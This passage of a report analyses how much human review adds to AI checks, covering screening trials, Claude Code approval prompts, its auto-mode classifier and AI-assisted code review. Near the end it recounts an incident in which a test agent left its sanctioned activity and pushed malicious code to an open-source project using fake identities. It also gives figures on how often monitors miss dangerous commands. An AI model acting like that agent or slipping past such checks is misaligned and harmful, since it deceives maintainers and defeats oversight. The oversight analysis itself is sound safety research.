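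Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when the researchers measured their unaided performance, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest the loss may therefore be temporary. Their trial also has weaknesses. Every doctor went through the phases in the same order, so growing experience could have hidden a decline, and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

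Both studies measured how well doctors search on their own. Neither measured how many of an AI's errors they catch, though a doctor whose unaided search got worse would probably catch fewer growths that the AI missed.

People can also respond badly to a failure without having lost any lasting skill. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* describes a review of experiments by Onnasch and colleagues, which found that as automation took over more of a task, routine performance improved, but people knew less about what was going on and did worse when the automation failed and they had to take over. For example, a pilot may still know how to fly but need time to work out what the autopilot was doing.

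Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to AI as they did to search engines. They reply that judging a web page is much easier than following an agent's plan while the agent carries it out, and that AI is improving too quickly for people to keep up. Their warning seems reasonable, but part of their evidence for declining ability is personal accounts and a study of brain activity in people writing essays. The colonoscopy results are more relevant, but they don't yet show that the loss is permanent.

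### What the check is worth

The next table shows how these effects could change the value of a human check over 10,000 AI actions. The catch rates are illustrative, and in each row the person wrongly objects to 1% of correct actions. The last column is based on a cost of $1 per review and $10 per wrongful objection, or about $11,000 in total.

| AI errors | Catch rate | Errors caught | Errors that get through | Wrongful objections | Loss per error at which the check pays for itself |
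|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 50 | 50 | 99 | $220 |
| 10 | 20% | 2 | 8 | 100 | $5,500 |
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 | 0.95 | 100 | $220,000 |

The number of errors caught falls by a factor of 1,000 from the first row to the last. A factor of 100 comes from the AI making fewer errors, and a factor of ten from the lower catch rate. The loss per error has to be 1,000 times as large for the check to remain worth its cost.

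That can happen, because organisations may give more reliable AI systems more consequential work. If each error in the last row would cost $1 million, the check saves $50,000 on average and is well worth its $11,000 cost, even though it catches only one error in every 200,000 actions. But it is still far too weak to make the system safe, because 95% of the errors get through, leaving an expected loss of $950,000.

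Assuming a constant false alarm rate may be too pessimistic, since people who expect fewer errors tend to object less. If the rate in the last row fell to 0.1%, there would be only ten wrongful objections. But the loss per error at which the check pays for itself would only fall from $220,000 to $202,000, because most of the cost is the time spent reviewing.

Wharton notes that a company might rationally choose a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged. In the cases in the table, that choice would let more errors through. It could make sense if the better AI were only slightly better. For example, if the better AI cut errors from 100 to 60 but the share that people caught fell from 50% to 10%, 54 errors would get through instead of 50.

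The catch rates in the table could reflect both how often reviewers look properly at an output and how often they recognise an error when they do. Reviewers who look properly at 80% of outputs and recognise 62.5% of the errors in them catch 50% of errors overall. If they look properly at 20% of outputs and recognise 25% of the errors, they catch 5%. Better pay or more rest might get this second group to look properly at every output, but they would still catch only 25% of errors. Catching more would require more skill, better information or a different kind of check.

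### Planting errors on purpose

Organisations can measure how often reviewers catch errors by hiding known errors among an AI's real outputs and recording whether reviewers object. Rare errors otherwise provide very little data. An AI that is wrong once in 10,000 cases makes only about 20 errors in 200,000 actions, and nobody may ever discover the ones that reviewers miss. If reviewers catch five of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between about 2% and 11%.

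The planted errors have to resemble real ones. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes planting bugs in AI-written code for students, mostly through small, plausible slips. Yin and colleagues also suggest reusing real AI mistakes that people have corrected. These look natural but leave out mistakes that nobody noticed, so a test based on them could overstate the catch rate. Whoever plants an error also has to make sure it never reaches a patient or a live system.

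Planted errors can also solve the payment problem, at least in theory. If a share ρ of cases contain planted errors and reviewers earn a bonus b for each one they correct, their best effort satisfies

ρ × b × q′(e) = c′(e)

for a reviewer who cares only about average pay. The AI's own error rate no longer appears. In the earlier example, where a $1 check catches half of all errors, planting errors in 2% of cases would make a bonus of $100 sufficient however reliable the AI became. The bonuses would cost about $1 per case on average. This works only if reviewers can't distinguish planted errors from real outputs without checking them. Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on real survey and protein data, but with simulated workers who respond to pay as the theory assumes.

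It is less clear that planted errors make people better at finding real ones. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies for the prevalence effect, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Making people respond more slowly, having two people search together, and adding common targets alongside the rare ones didn't help. The last result suggests that planting easy errors may do little to help people detect unusual ones. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people find more of the rare ones, but they also produced more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not catch more cancers than having two people screen each image.

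More false alarms are a serious drawback when real errors are very rare. Suppose that in the last row of the table, bursts of planted errors raise the catch rate from 5% to 20% and the false alarm rate from 1% to 3%. Reviewers would then catch an extra 0.15 real errors per 10,000 actions and wrongly object to 200 more correct ones. This is worthwhile only if an error does more than about 1,300 times as much harm as a wrongful objection, before counting the burden of the planted cases.

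Mitchell and colleagues suggest treating missed test cases as a sign that a reviewer needs a break, a different task or retraining. They acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may learn to do well on the measure without getting better at the job.

### Fewer cases, more rest and practice

Sending reviewers only the cases where the AI is most likely to be wrong also makes errors less rare for them. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and leave the uncertain ones to people. Suppose an AI makes one error in 10,000 actions, and a filter selects 500 actions that contain 80% of its errors on average. Errors are then 16 times as common among the cases people review, and each case can get 20 times as much attention. If the catch rate rises from 5% to 25% and the false alarm rate stays at 1%, reviewers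 catch an average of 0.2 errors instead of 0.05 and raise five false alarms instead of 100.

Even so, only 0.16% of the selected actions would be wrong, which is lower than the target rate in Wolfe's 1% condition. The other 9,500 actions would have no human check. Limiting review to high-stakes actions does not necessarily make errors more common among the actions reviewed, so reviewers may still go months without seeing one.

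Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotation and breaks, which address fatigue and wandering attention. These can't do much about rarity or subtlety, since a well-rested reviewer still sees one error in 10,000 cases and may not recognise it. Making each check easier could help more. In the payment example, a tool that halved the effort of a check without reducing its catch rate would halve the bonus needed to motivate the reviewer.

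Practice without AI is the most direct remedy for lost skill. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* compares it to requiring pilots to fly regularly without autopilot. But practising on live cases can do more harm than human review prevents. If a person who is right 95% of the time handles 500 of 10,000 cases without help, they make about 25 errors. An AI that is wrong once in 10,000 cases would average 0.05 errors on those 500, and review could prevent at most about one error across all 10,000. Reviewers can avoid this harm by practising on past cases with known answers, or by having the AI check their work before anyone acts on it.

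## Trials of AI and human readers in cancer screening

Breast cancer screening is probably the best-measured case of people and AI sharing a safety task. The task changes little from year to year, follow-up eventually reveals many of the missed cancers, and the studies cover hundreds of thousands of women. Most of the studies test whether AI can take over some of the reading without doing harm. A few also report enough detail to work out what a human reader adds to the AI.

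Many European programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram (an X-ray image of the breasts). If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, also called a consensus discussion, where two or more readers decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. Some centres also arbitrate cases in which both readers suspect cancer. Either reader can therefore flag a case, but the arbitrators can decide against recall.

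An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose between two screening rounds, after a normal result. Interval cancers are the best evidence of what the readers missed, but many were not visible at screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists reviewed the mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and could see signs of cancer in only 37.

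### Two large studies of AI-supported reading

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. The AI scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*.

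*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a German study that was larger but not randomised. Two people still read every mammogram, and the 119 radiologists at 12 sites chose case by case whether to use a viewer with AI support. The AI tagged the least suspicious examinations, about 57% of the total, as normal. If a radiologist using the viewer cleared an examination that the AI rated highly suspicious, an alert called the safety net showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again.

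| | MASAI, with AI | MASAI, without AI | PRAIM, with AI | PRAIM, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 | 260,739 | 201,079 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women | 22 | 20 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | Not reported | Not reported |

The MASAI group sizes come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, and the detection rates come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. The MASAI recall rates come from *Augmentation or erosion?* and cover only the first 80,033 women.

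In MASAI, AI support cut the radiologists' reading by 44%. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a plausible range of 0.65 to 1.18. The top of that range was just below the limit of 1.20 that the researchers set in advance. AI-supported reading is therefore unlikely to be much worse than double reading, but the apparent drop from about 93 interval cancers to about 82 could easily be due to chance. Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but that group had only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would presumably have surfaced later or not at all.

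PRAIM's results depend heavily on a statistical adjustment. Some radiologists read the normal-tagged examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, which put more of the suspicious cases in the comparison group. Before the adjustment, the AI group had 8% more cancers and 16% more recalls. After the adjustment, it had 17.6% more cancers and 2.5% fewer recalls. More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become dangerous.

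Neither study compared AI-supported reading with the AI alone. In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial provides evidence about removing the second reader but not about removing both.

### Cancers in examinations the AI had cleared

In PRAIM's AI group, radiologists read 154,891 examinations that the AI tagged as normal. They recalled 1,905 of the women and found 20 cancers, so about 94 women without cancer had further tests for each cancer found. For the other recalls in the group, the figure was about five. Reading an examination tagged as normal took 39 seconds on average, so if both readers took that long, they spent about 170 hours reading for each cancer found.

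Readers found cancer about one-fiftieth as often in the AI group's normal-tagged examinations as in the group as a whole, and the tag gave them another reason not to expect it. Where neither radiologist used the AI viewer, readers found 25 cancers in 107,164 normal-tagged examinations, 1.8 times the rate for such examinations in the AI group. The tag may have made readers less thorough. But the difference is only slightly larger than chance would explain, some radiologists in the comparison group had seen the tag in their worklists, and radiologists using the viewer recalled a slightly higher share of women with normal tags than the comparison group did.

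Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal. Cancer detection would have been 16.7% higher than with ordinary double reading, instead of 17.6% higher. Recalls would have been 15.0% lower, instead of 2.5% lower, and the reading workload would have fallen by more than half.

*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) tested a similar arrangement on 31,301 women in Spain. Every examination went through both standard double reading and a process in which the AI cleared low-risk cases by itself and two radiologists read the rest with its help. The AI-assisted process cut the radiologists' work by 63.6% and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 under standard reading. However, it failed the trial's test on recalls, which rose from 4.8% to 5.5% of women, according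 to Allegretto in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*.

The extra recalls came from the cases that people read with AI support, since the second process recalled none of the women whose cases the AI cleared. The gain in cancers detected is a net figure, so the AI could have wrongly cleared some cancers if the AI-supported readers found more in the other cases.

### AI alone, and AI with a radiologist

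*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports the closest thing to a direct test of the human contribution. At a Stockholm hospital, two radiologists and an AI read the mammograms of 55,581 women without seeing one another's verdicts. If any of the three flagged a case, two radiologists discussed it. The researchers could then work out what each combination of readers would have found.

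| First reading by | Sent to discussion | Recalled, no cancer | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3,162 | 615 | 246 |
| AI and one radiologist | 4,972 | 1,295 | 261 |
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,379 | 250 |
| AI and two radiologists | 6,002 | 1,447 | 269 |

The AI and one radiologist together found 15 more cancers than the AI alone, but they also caused 680 more false recalls, about 45 for each additional cancer. A radiologist had to read each of the 55,581 mammograms, or about 3,700 for each additional cancer.

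The radiologist's objections were still informative. Of the 52,419 women whom the AI cleared, 23 (0.04%) had a cancer that at least one radiologist noticed. Among the 1,810 of these women whom the radiologist flagged, 15 (0.8%) had cancer. Cancer was therefore about 19 times as common among the flagged women as among all the women the AI cleared, although more than 99% of the objections were false alarms.

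On these figures, the radiologist caught 15 of the AI's 23 known misses, a conditional catch rate of 65%. The true rate must be lower, because the figures exclude cancers that all three readers missed. If interval cancers were as common in this study as in MASAI's AI group, there would be another 86 cancers. If 31% of those were visible, as in the Swiss sample, and the AI missed them too, the radiologist would have caught 15 of about 50 visible cancers, or 30%.

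"AI alone" is also a misleading name for the first row, because two radiologists discussed every case that the AI flagged and dismissed 2,301 of the 3,162. Without them, the AI would have recalled 5.7% of the women instead of 1.5%. The radiologists mostly contributed by cancelling false alarms, which is a different job from finding cancers that the AI missed.

### Correct alarms that arbitrators cancelled

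People who cancel an AI's false alarms will also cancel some correct alarms. Two British studies of the same Google system show how much this can matter. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran the system on past mammograms from 115,973 women and counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months. The AI flagged 54.1% of these cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. It correctly cleared 94.3% of the other women, compared with 95.2% for the reader. Before arbitration, replacing the second reader with the AI led to 17.7% more cancers being flagged.

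Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, then had 22 readers carry out the arbitration for 45,602 women. Almost all of the gain disappeared. With the AI as second reader, screening found 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.6 for two human readers. The loss was greatest for the 371 cancers that the original screening had missed, which doctors diagnosed between rounds or at the next round:

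| | First reader and AI | Two human readers |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged before arbitration | 124 | 51 |
| Recalled after arbitration | 31 | 21 |

The arbitrators overruled 93 of the AI's correct recalls across all cancers, and 2,307 of its 3,124 false recalls. Letting the overruled recalls stand would have added about 25 false recalls for each additional cancer detected.

That makes the arbitrators look worse than they were. Warren and colleagues knew the cancer's location in 84 of the 93 cases, and in 36 of those the AI had marked only the wrong places, so a recall might not have found the cancer. Counting only the other 48 cases, in which the AI correctly marked at least one cancer, gives 48 false recalls per cancer, close to the 45 for adding a radiologist in Stockholm. The two estimates come from different programmes and AI systems, but they suggest that acting on more of the AI's alarms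 could find extra cancers with about as many false recalls per cancer as adding a human's alarms.

Some of the arbitrators' mistakes may have come from comparing mammograms with earlier ones, which this AI does not analyse. Earlier images were available for 75% of the wrongly overruled cases, compared with about half of all cases arbitrated with the AI. An unchanged image is usually reassuring, but a slow-growing cancer may also look unchanged.

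de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, found the same habit in live use in Aberdeen. Among 10,889 women, the AI flagged 1,345 whom double reading had not recalled. People reviewed these cases again, recalled 55 and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 that routine screening had found. The commonest reason for dismissing a flag, in 54% of dismissals, was that nothing notable had changed since the previous mammogram. Four of the 11 cancers had already been through arbitration once before the AI's flag brought them back.

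Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,290 women whose flags were dismissed in Aberdeen had cancer, because the three-year follow-up isn't available. In PRAIM, radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 safety-net alerts they saw and found 204 cancers, but the number of cancers among the 1,156 they rejected is also unknown. Dembrower and colleagues suspect that arbitrators are more willing to dismiss an AI's flag when they know that two colleagues saw nothing. If so, the human readings, which were meant to add independent evidence, also made it harder for the AI to correct human errors.

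### Removing one reader or both

The case for replacing one of two human readers is strong where the AI suits the local programme. In Stockholm, the AI and one radiologist found more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls. The radiologist Wendie Berg, commenting on MASAI in Diagnostic Imaging (2026), called replacing a human double reader in Europe "an excellent use case for AI". Jessie Gommers, MASAI's lead author, was more cautious in AJMC, describing the results as a potential justification for easing radiologists' workloads.

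Other programmes had less favourable results. In the Australian cohort of *Artificial intelligence (AI) for breast cancer screening*, the AI cleared 81% of healthy women, compared with 97% for radiologists, and replacing one reader with the AI lowered detection from 6.97 to 6.37 cancers per 1,000. According to *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, most studies in which AI alone equalled or beat radiologists had a high risk of bias.

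Replacing a human reader with AI can also create more arbitration work, which offsets some of the reading time saved. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* found in simulations that the share of cases needing arbitration rose from 3.3% to 12.3%, although total human work fell by at least 30%. Roy, Sossavi and Molière, in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, prefer triage, in which the AI's risk score determines how much human reading a case gets. A Danish simulation on 249,402 mammograms, *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, supports triage. Screening missed slightly more cancers than double reading when the AI was the second reader, but it missed slightly fewer and needed less arbitration when the AI replaced both readers for low-risk and high-risk cases.

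Supporters of removing both readers from low-risk cases can point to PRAIM's 94 false recalls per cancer and to the Spanish trial. Dembrower and colleagues raise several objections to going further and letting AI do all the first reading. No doctor would look at most mammograms, so it would be unclear who was responsible for a missed cancer, and the public might not accept this arrangement. Radiologists would get less training, a concern that the mixed colonoscopy results do not settle. The AI would also need access to earlier images and current symptoms, which human readers already take into account.

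Some of these objections are about the current software. The Google system could not process 8.7% of the British examinations, for example because the woman had implants, and those examinations still need two human readers. Later versions may be able to process them, and may also use earlier images.

How far these results apply to other human checks depends on how similar the task is. In Stockholm the AI was about as good as a pair of radiologists, so the results can't show what a reader would add to a far better AI. Tumours also don't adapt to what readers miss, as an adversary would. A biopsy can usually settle whether a recall was right, but there is no equivalent test for a long report or a large change to a program.

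Even on this stable task, the AI's behaviour can change without warning. When Kelly and colleagues ran the Google system alongside live screening at two London services, it flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers had set the system's threshold using mammograms from 2016, and both the equipment and the women screened may have changed by 2023. The excess was obvious within about two weeks, and they adjusted the threshold.

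If nobody read the examinations the AI cleared, a drift towards missing more cancers would be harder to notice. Radiologists in PRAIM found 20 cancers in 154,891 cleared examinations, so a random 5% sample would contain about one. If the AI began to miss five times as many, the sample would contain only about five, and a programme of that size would need more than a year to collect them. Testing the AI on old mammograms with known cancers would be quicker, but it can't reveal a fault that appears only with a new scanner.

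## Human approval and review of AI agents in use

Radiologists read mammograms as their main job, but most people who supervise an AI agent are trying to get something else done. A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code works through a task in many small steps. In manual mode, it pauses for the developer's approval before steps that might do harm. It usually shows the command it would run, such as one that deletes a folder or uploads a file, and the developer can approve or veto it.

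Developers rarely reject an agent's commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an approval rate of 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These rates don't prove that developers are careless, because nearly all the commands are probably harmless. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of all commands. Testing whether people notice dangerous commands requires planting some among the harmless ones.

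### A thousand planted commands

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of a permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic also tested "auto mode", in which an AI classifier decides whether each action is acceptable instead of the user, on the same commands. The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89.0%).

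The classifier alone blocked 800 commands, and people alone blocked six. Anthropic did not publish the other two cells of the table, but we can work them out by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Person approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed (5.2%). If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16. A gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if the 1,053 trials were unrelated. But Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used, and if a few of them account for most of the classifier's misses, the evidence that people and the classifier tend to miss the same commands is weaker. Some commands may look harmless to both people and models.

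Adding a human veto to the classifier would have stopped 943 dangerous commands instead of 937, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the human and classifier errors had been independent, the share would have been 90.5%. The overlap in their errors therefore lowered it by less than one percentage point. The veto added so little mainly because people caught few dangerous commands of any kind.

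The same table shows that people approved 800 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked. If each block had gone to a person for a final decision, and they had judged it the same way, only 137 of the 1,053 commands would have been stopped. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because people would presumably look harder at a command after a warning.

Showing people only the blocked actions is easier to justify than showing them everything. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real actions by its own staff, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the classifier blocks 89% of those. About 18% of the blocked actions would then be dangerous, so a reviewer would see one dangerous action in every five or six instead of one in every 1,000. In practice, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user after a block. After three blocks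 in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode returns to manual approval. This gives control to the person, who is the weaker judge, in the sessions where the classifier has found the most trouble, although the run of blocks is a strong warning.

The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The overall figure of 13.6% is closer to the early rate, so most testers probably met their dangerous command fairly early. A developer who answers hundreds of prompts a day might do worse than the average tester. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline. People who click quickly reach 50 prompts sooner, so the late group may have included more careless testers.

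This example assumes that one command in 10,000 is dangerous and that a person with such a veto spends five seconds on each prompt. In a million commands, the classifier would miss 11 dangerous ones, and the person would catch an average of 0.57 commands out of those 11. Reviewing the prompts would take about 1,400 hours, or some 2,400 hours for each dangerous command caught. Developers reject about 3% of commands in ordinary use, so the person would also reject around 30,000, nearly all of them harmless.

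### How far the result applies to real users

The testers worked in a test environment, with none of their own files at risk. Real users have more to lose and, unlike the testers, know what they want the agent to do.

The classifier's main weakness is in inferring what the user has agreed to, which the user already knows. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

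The study therefore left out much of the private information that could make a weaker judge useful. A developer working on their own project might catch more than 5.2% of what the classifier misses, but there is little sign that developers use this advantage. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

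Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Among the sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, and people who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work. An AI model graded the harm, and the sample included only accounts that had agreed to share their data.

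The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode. If they flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 auto mode sessions, the rates above would give 6.3 harmful sessions with manual approval and 7.2 with auto mode, reversing the comparison. Nothing suggests that the flagging was this uneven, but the published percentages don't rule it out.

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. In a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that people stop paying attention when they have to keep confirming actions. But he pointed out that the classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks that hide instructions in the material an agent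 reads.

Other tests of the classifier give very different results. After Anthropic strengthened it with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, it missed 7% of a set of synthetic attacks. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites outside testing in which the classifier missed as many as 81% of attacks and 36.8% of actions fell outside its scope. Some of these gaps may be deliberate, because Anthropic lets the agent edit files inside a project without consulting the classifier. The paper gives no comparable figures for human reviewers.

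A human veto adds more when the classifier is weak. If the classifier missed 81% of dangerous actions and people caught 5.2% of those, a veto would raise the total caught by 4.2 percentage points instead of 0.6. But in the August study, people would have had to catch more than six times as many commands to match the classifier, and better motivation alone seems unlikely to close that gap.

Anthropic has since made auto mode the starting mode on every plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. Testers in the August study approved most of the clearly dangerous commands they saw, so the study doesn't show that people would do this well. The advice makes sense only if reviewing a high-stakes change differs from clicking through a series of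 prompts.

### What reviewers can see

There is some evidence that people look more closely at other kinds of request. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for single commands. This suggests that people read plans and have opinions about them. But the rejection rates don't measure how often users catch unsafe actions, because someone may reject a safe plan that isn't what they wanted.

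A plan also gives reviewers more information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), failures of user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking them, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few reports involved both). For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. Even a well-rested, attentive reviewer could not tell from the prompt whether the script was safe.

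Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its actions carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance. An agent can delete data or read a password without leaving any trace in the finished code, so reviewing the code afterwards doesn't replace checking the action.

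Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving six of the seven types of action less carefully than other developers did.

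In a survey, developers who inspected diffs, which show the lines changed in a file, were less likely to approve four types of sensitive action without close review. The survey relied on self-reports, and careful people may be more likely both to inspect diffs and to review sensitive actions closely. Still, the finding fits the idea that reviewers need something concrete to examine.

### Code review when output doubled

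Code review gives people more to examine than a permission prompt does. A developer submits changes as a pull request, which colleagues can read, comment on and ask to have corrected before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI.

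By April 2026, output per active developer had roughly doubled, and the company's total number of pull requests was 3.1 times its early-2025 level. The number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as much to review. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened to every 100 pull requests' worth of work:

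| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |
| An AI system reviewed | 19 | 260 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, so they had not stopped working. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved about twice as many without comment. The number of pull requests that nobody reviewed grew ninefold.

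This did not obviously lower quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. If human comments had been catching many serious faults that nothing else could, we might expect these measures to have worsened.

But the result doesn't show that human review was useless. AI review expanded at the same time and may have caught the faults that human reviewers would have caught, and the AI systems writing the code were also improving. He et al. warn that their measures miss defects that surface later, as well as outages and code that becomes hard to maintain. AI reviewers may also make some of the same errors as the AI that wrote the code, as models often do. In this study, people did not examine a random sample of the code that the AI reviewers passed, so the conditional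 catch rate of the company's human reviewers is unknown.

AI review doesn't seem to free up the time people need. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no evidence that AI review eliminates the difficulty of keeping up with AI-written code, though teams may adopt it because they are already struggling. In open-source AI projects, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human reviewers were writing fewer comments per thousand lines, even on code with no sign of AI involvement.

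### Malicious code that people refused

People did stop an AI agent in a much more serious case in July 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well several AI models could carry out cyberattacks in a simulated network. It had given them internet access and switched off some of their safety filters. In the worst of the incidents that followed, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model proposed malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press for its approval. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that one of the project's human maintainers refused the code.

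The maintainer had help from Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student looking for projects to work on, who had spotted the code and posted a warning (Reuters, 2026). Two accounts run by the agent insisted that he was mistaken, and he began to doubt himself. He then ran the code in an isolated environment and asked Anthropic's Claude to help evaluate it, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). The test and Claude's evaluation both supported his original judgement, and the maintainer rejected the update for security reasons.

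This case doesn't compare unaided people with an AI, because Demir became suspicious and chose to run a test, but a model from the same company as the agent's helped him interpret the code. He also had to withstand pressure from the agent's own explanations, which human reviewers usually read. Anthropic removes these explanations before auto mode's classifier sees an action, so that they can't sway its decision. Demir avoided the problem by testing the code instead of deciding whose account sounded more convincing.

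AISI judged that in several cases the margin had been narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". AISI's own staff noticed unusual network traffic only on 28 July, three days after the agents' unsanctioned activity began. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that this and other recent incidents had different causes, but that in all of them nobody was monitoring the agents.

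A single success is also weak evidence of how often people would catch such an attack. Even if reviewers caught only one attempt in 20, there would be a 5% chance that they caught this one. Demir found the code by luck while trying to improve his chances of getting an internship, and nobody knows whether the maintainer would have rejected it without his warning. The incident shows that people can catch a capable agent's malicious work under pressure, but it doesn't provide a catch rate to compare with the 13.6% in Anthropic's study.

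### Why the reviewers behaved so differently

The people who refused the malicious code were in a very different position from someone answering permission prompts. They were reviewing a stranger's code, whereas permission prompts come from an assistant that the user chose and that has usually been right. Demir could read and run the whole change and had time to investigate before the maintainer decided, while Anthropic's testers saw a command in the middle of another task.

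Refusing was also easier in the open-source case, because a project can carry on without a stranger's update, while a developer who rejects an agent's command may hold up their own work. The company that He and colleagues studied falls in between. Its reviewers could read the code, but they had twice as much of it to review and a target that rewarded finished pull requests.

No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time, so we can't say how much each matters. The fall from 17% to 5% suggests that the number of prompts matters, although the testers who reached 50 may have differed from the others. The comparison between plans and commands suggests that the form of the request matters too. Demir's case best illustrates independent evidence, because by running the code he learned something he couldn't have learned from the agent's arguments or his first impression.

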